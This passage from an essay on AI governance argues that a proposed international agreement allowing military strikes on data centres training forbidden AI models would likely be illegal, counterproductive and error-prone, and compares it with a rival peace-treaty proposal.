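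A strike to stop a state from training a model would probably count as aggression under international law. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", but training a model is not an armed attack. Many states reject any right to strike before an attack, and even those that accept one usually require the attack to be imminent. The parties could agree among themselves not to call a strike aggression, but the Charter overrides other treaties where they conflict, and a state outside the agreement would not have consented to it.

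Force also tends to destroy information. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to the secret enrichment work that the IAEA failed to notice, and some historians think the raid encouraged the change. The attacks on Iran in 2025 ended inspectors' access to the bombed sites. A strike on a data centre could destroy the chips and records while copies of the model survived elsewhere, which would leave other governments knowing less about the project than before.

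Threatening force could also discourage honest reporting. MIRI's agreement would permit attacks on the clusters it requires states to register. A government that feared its neighbours might leave its most valuable site off the register even if everything there was legal. The drafters could reduce this fear by banning strikes on any declared site that inspectors can still enter, so that reporting a site would protect it.

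Mistakes would also be likely. Data centres that train forbidden models look much like those that store hospital records or process bank payments, and "credible evidence" is a lower standard than proof. In 2003 the United States and Britain believed they had good evidence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but it had no stockpiles. A state acting in haste could also misjudge how its target would respond, particularly if the target was nuclear-armed.

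Carayannis and Draper think one of the main dangers a treaty should prevent is a pre-emptive strike by a country that believes a rival is close to building an ASI. A state could hardly belong to both their peace treaty and MIRI's agreement, since MIRI's would permit an attack that theirs forbids.

The threat of force is least believable against the countries that matter most. No government could bomb data centres in the United States, China or Russia without risking nuclear war. Force might stop a secret project in a small country with no powerful allies, but such a country would probably depend on imported chips, and cutting off its supply would be safer.
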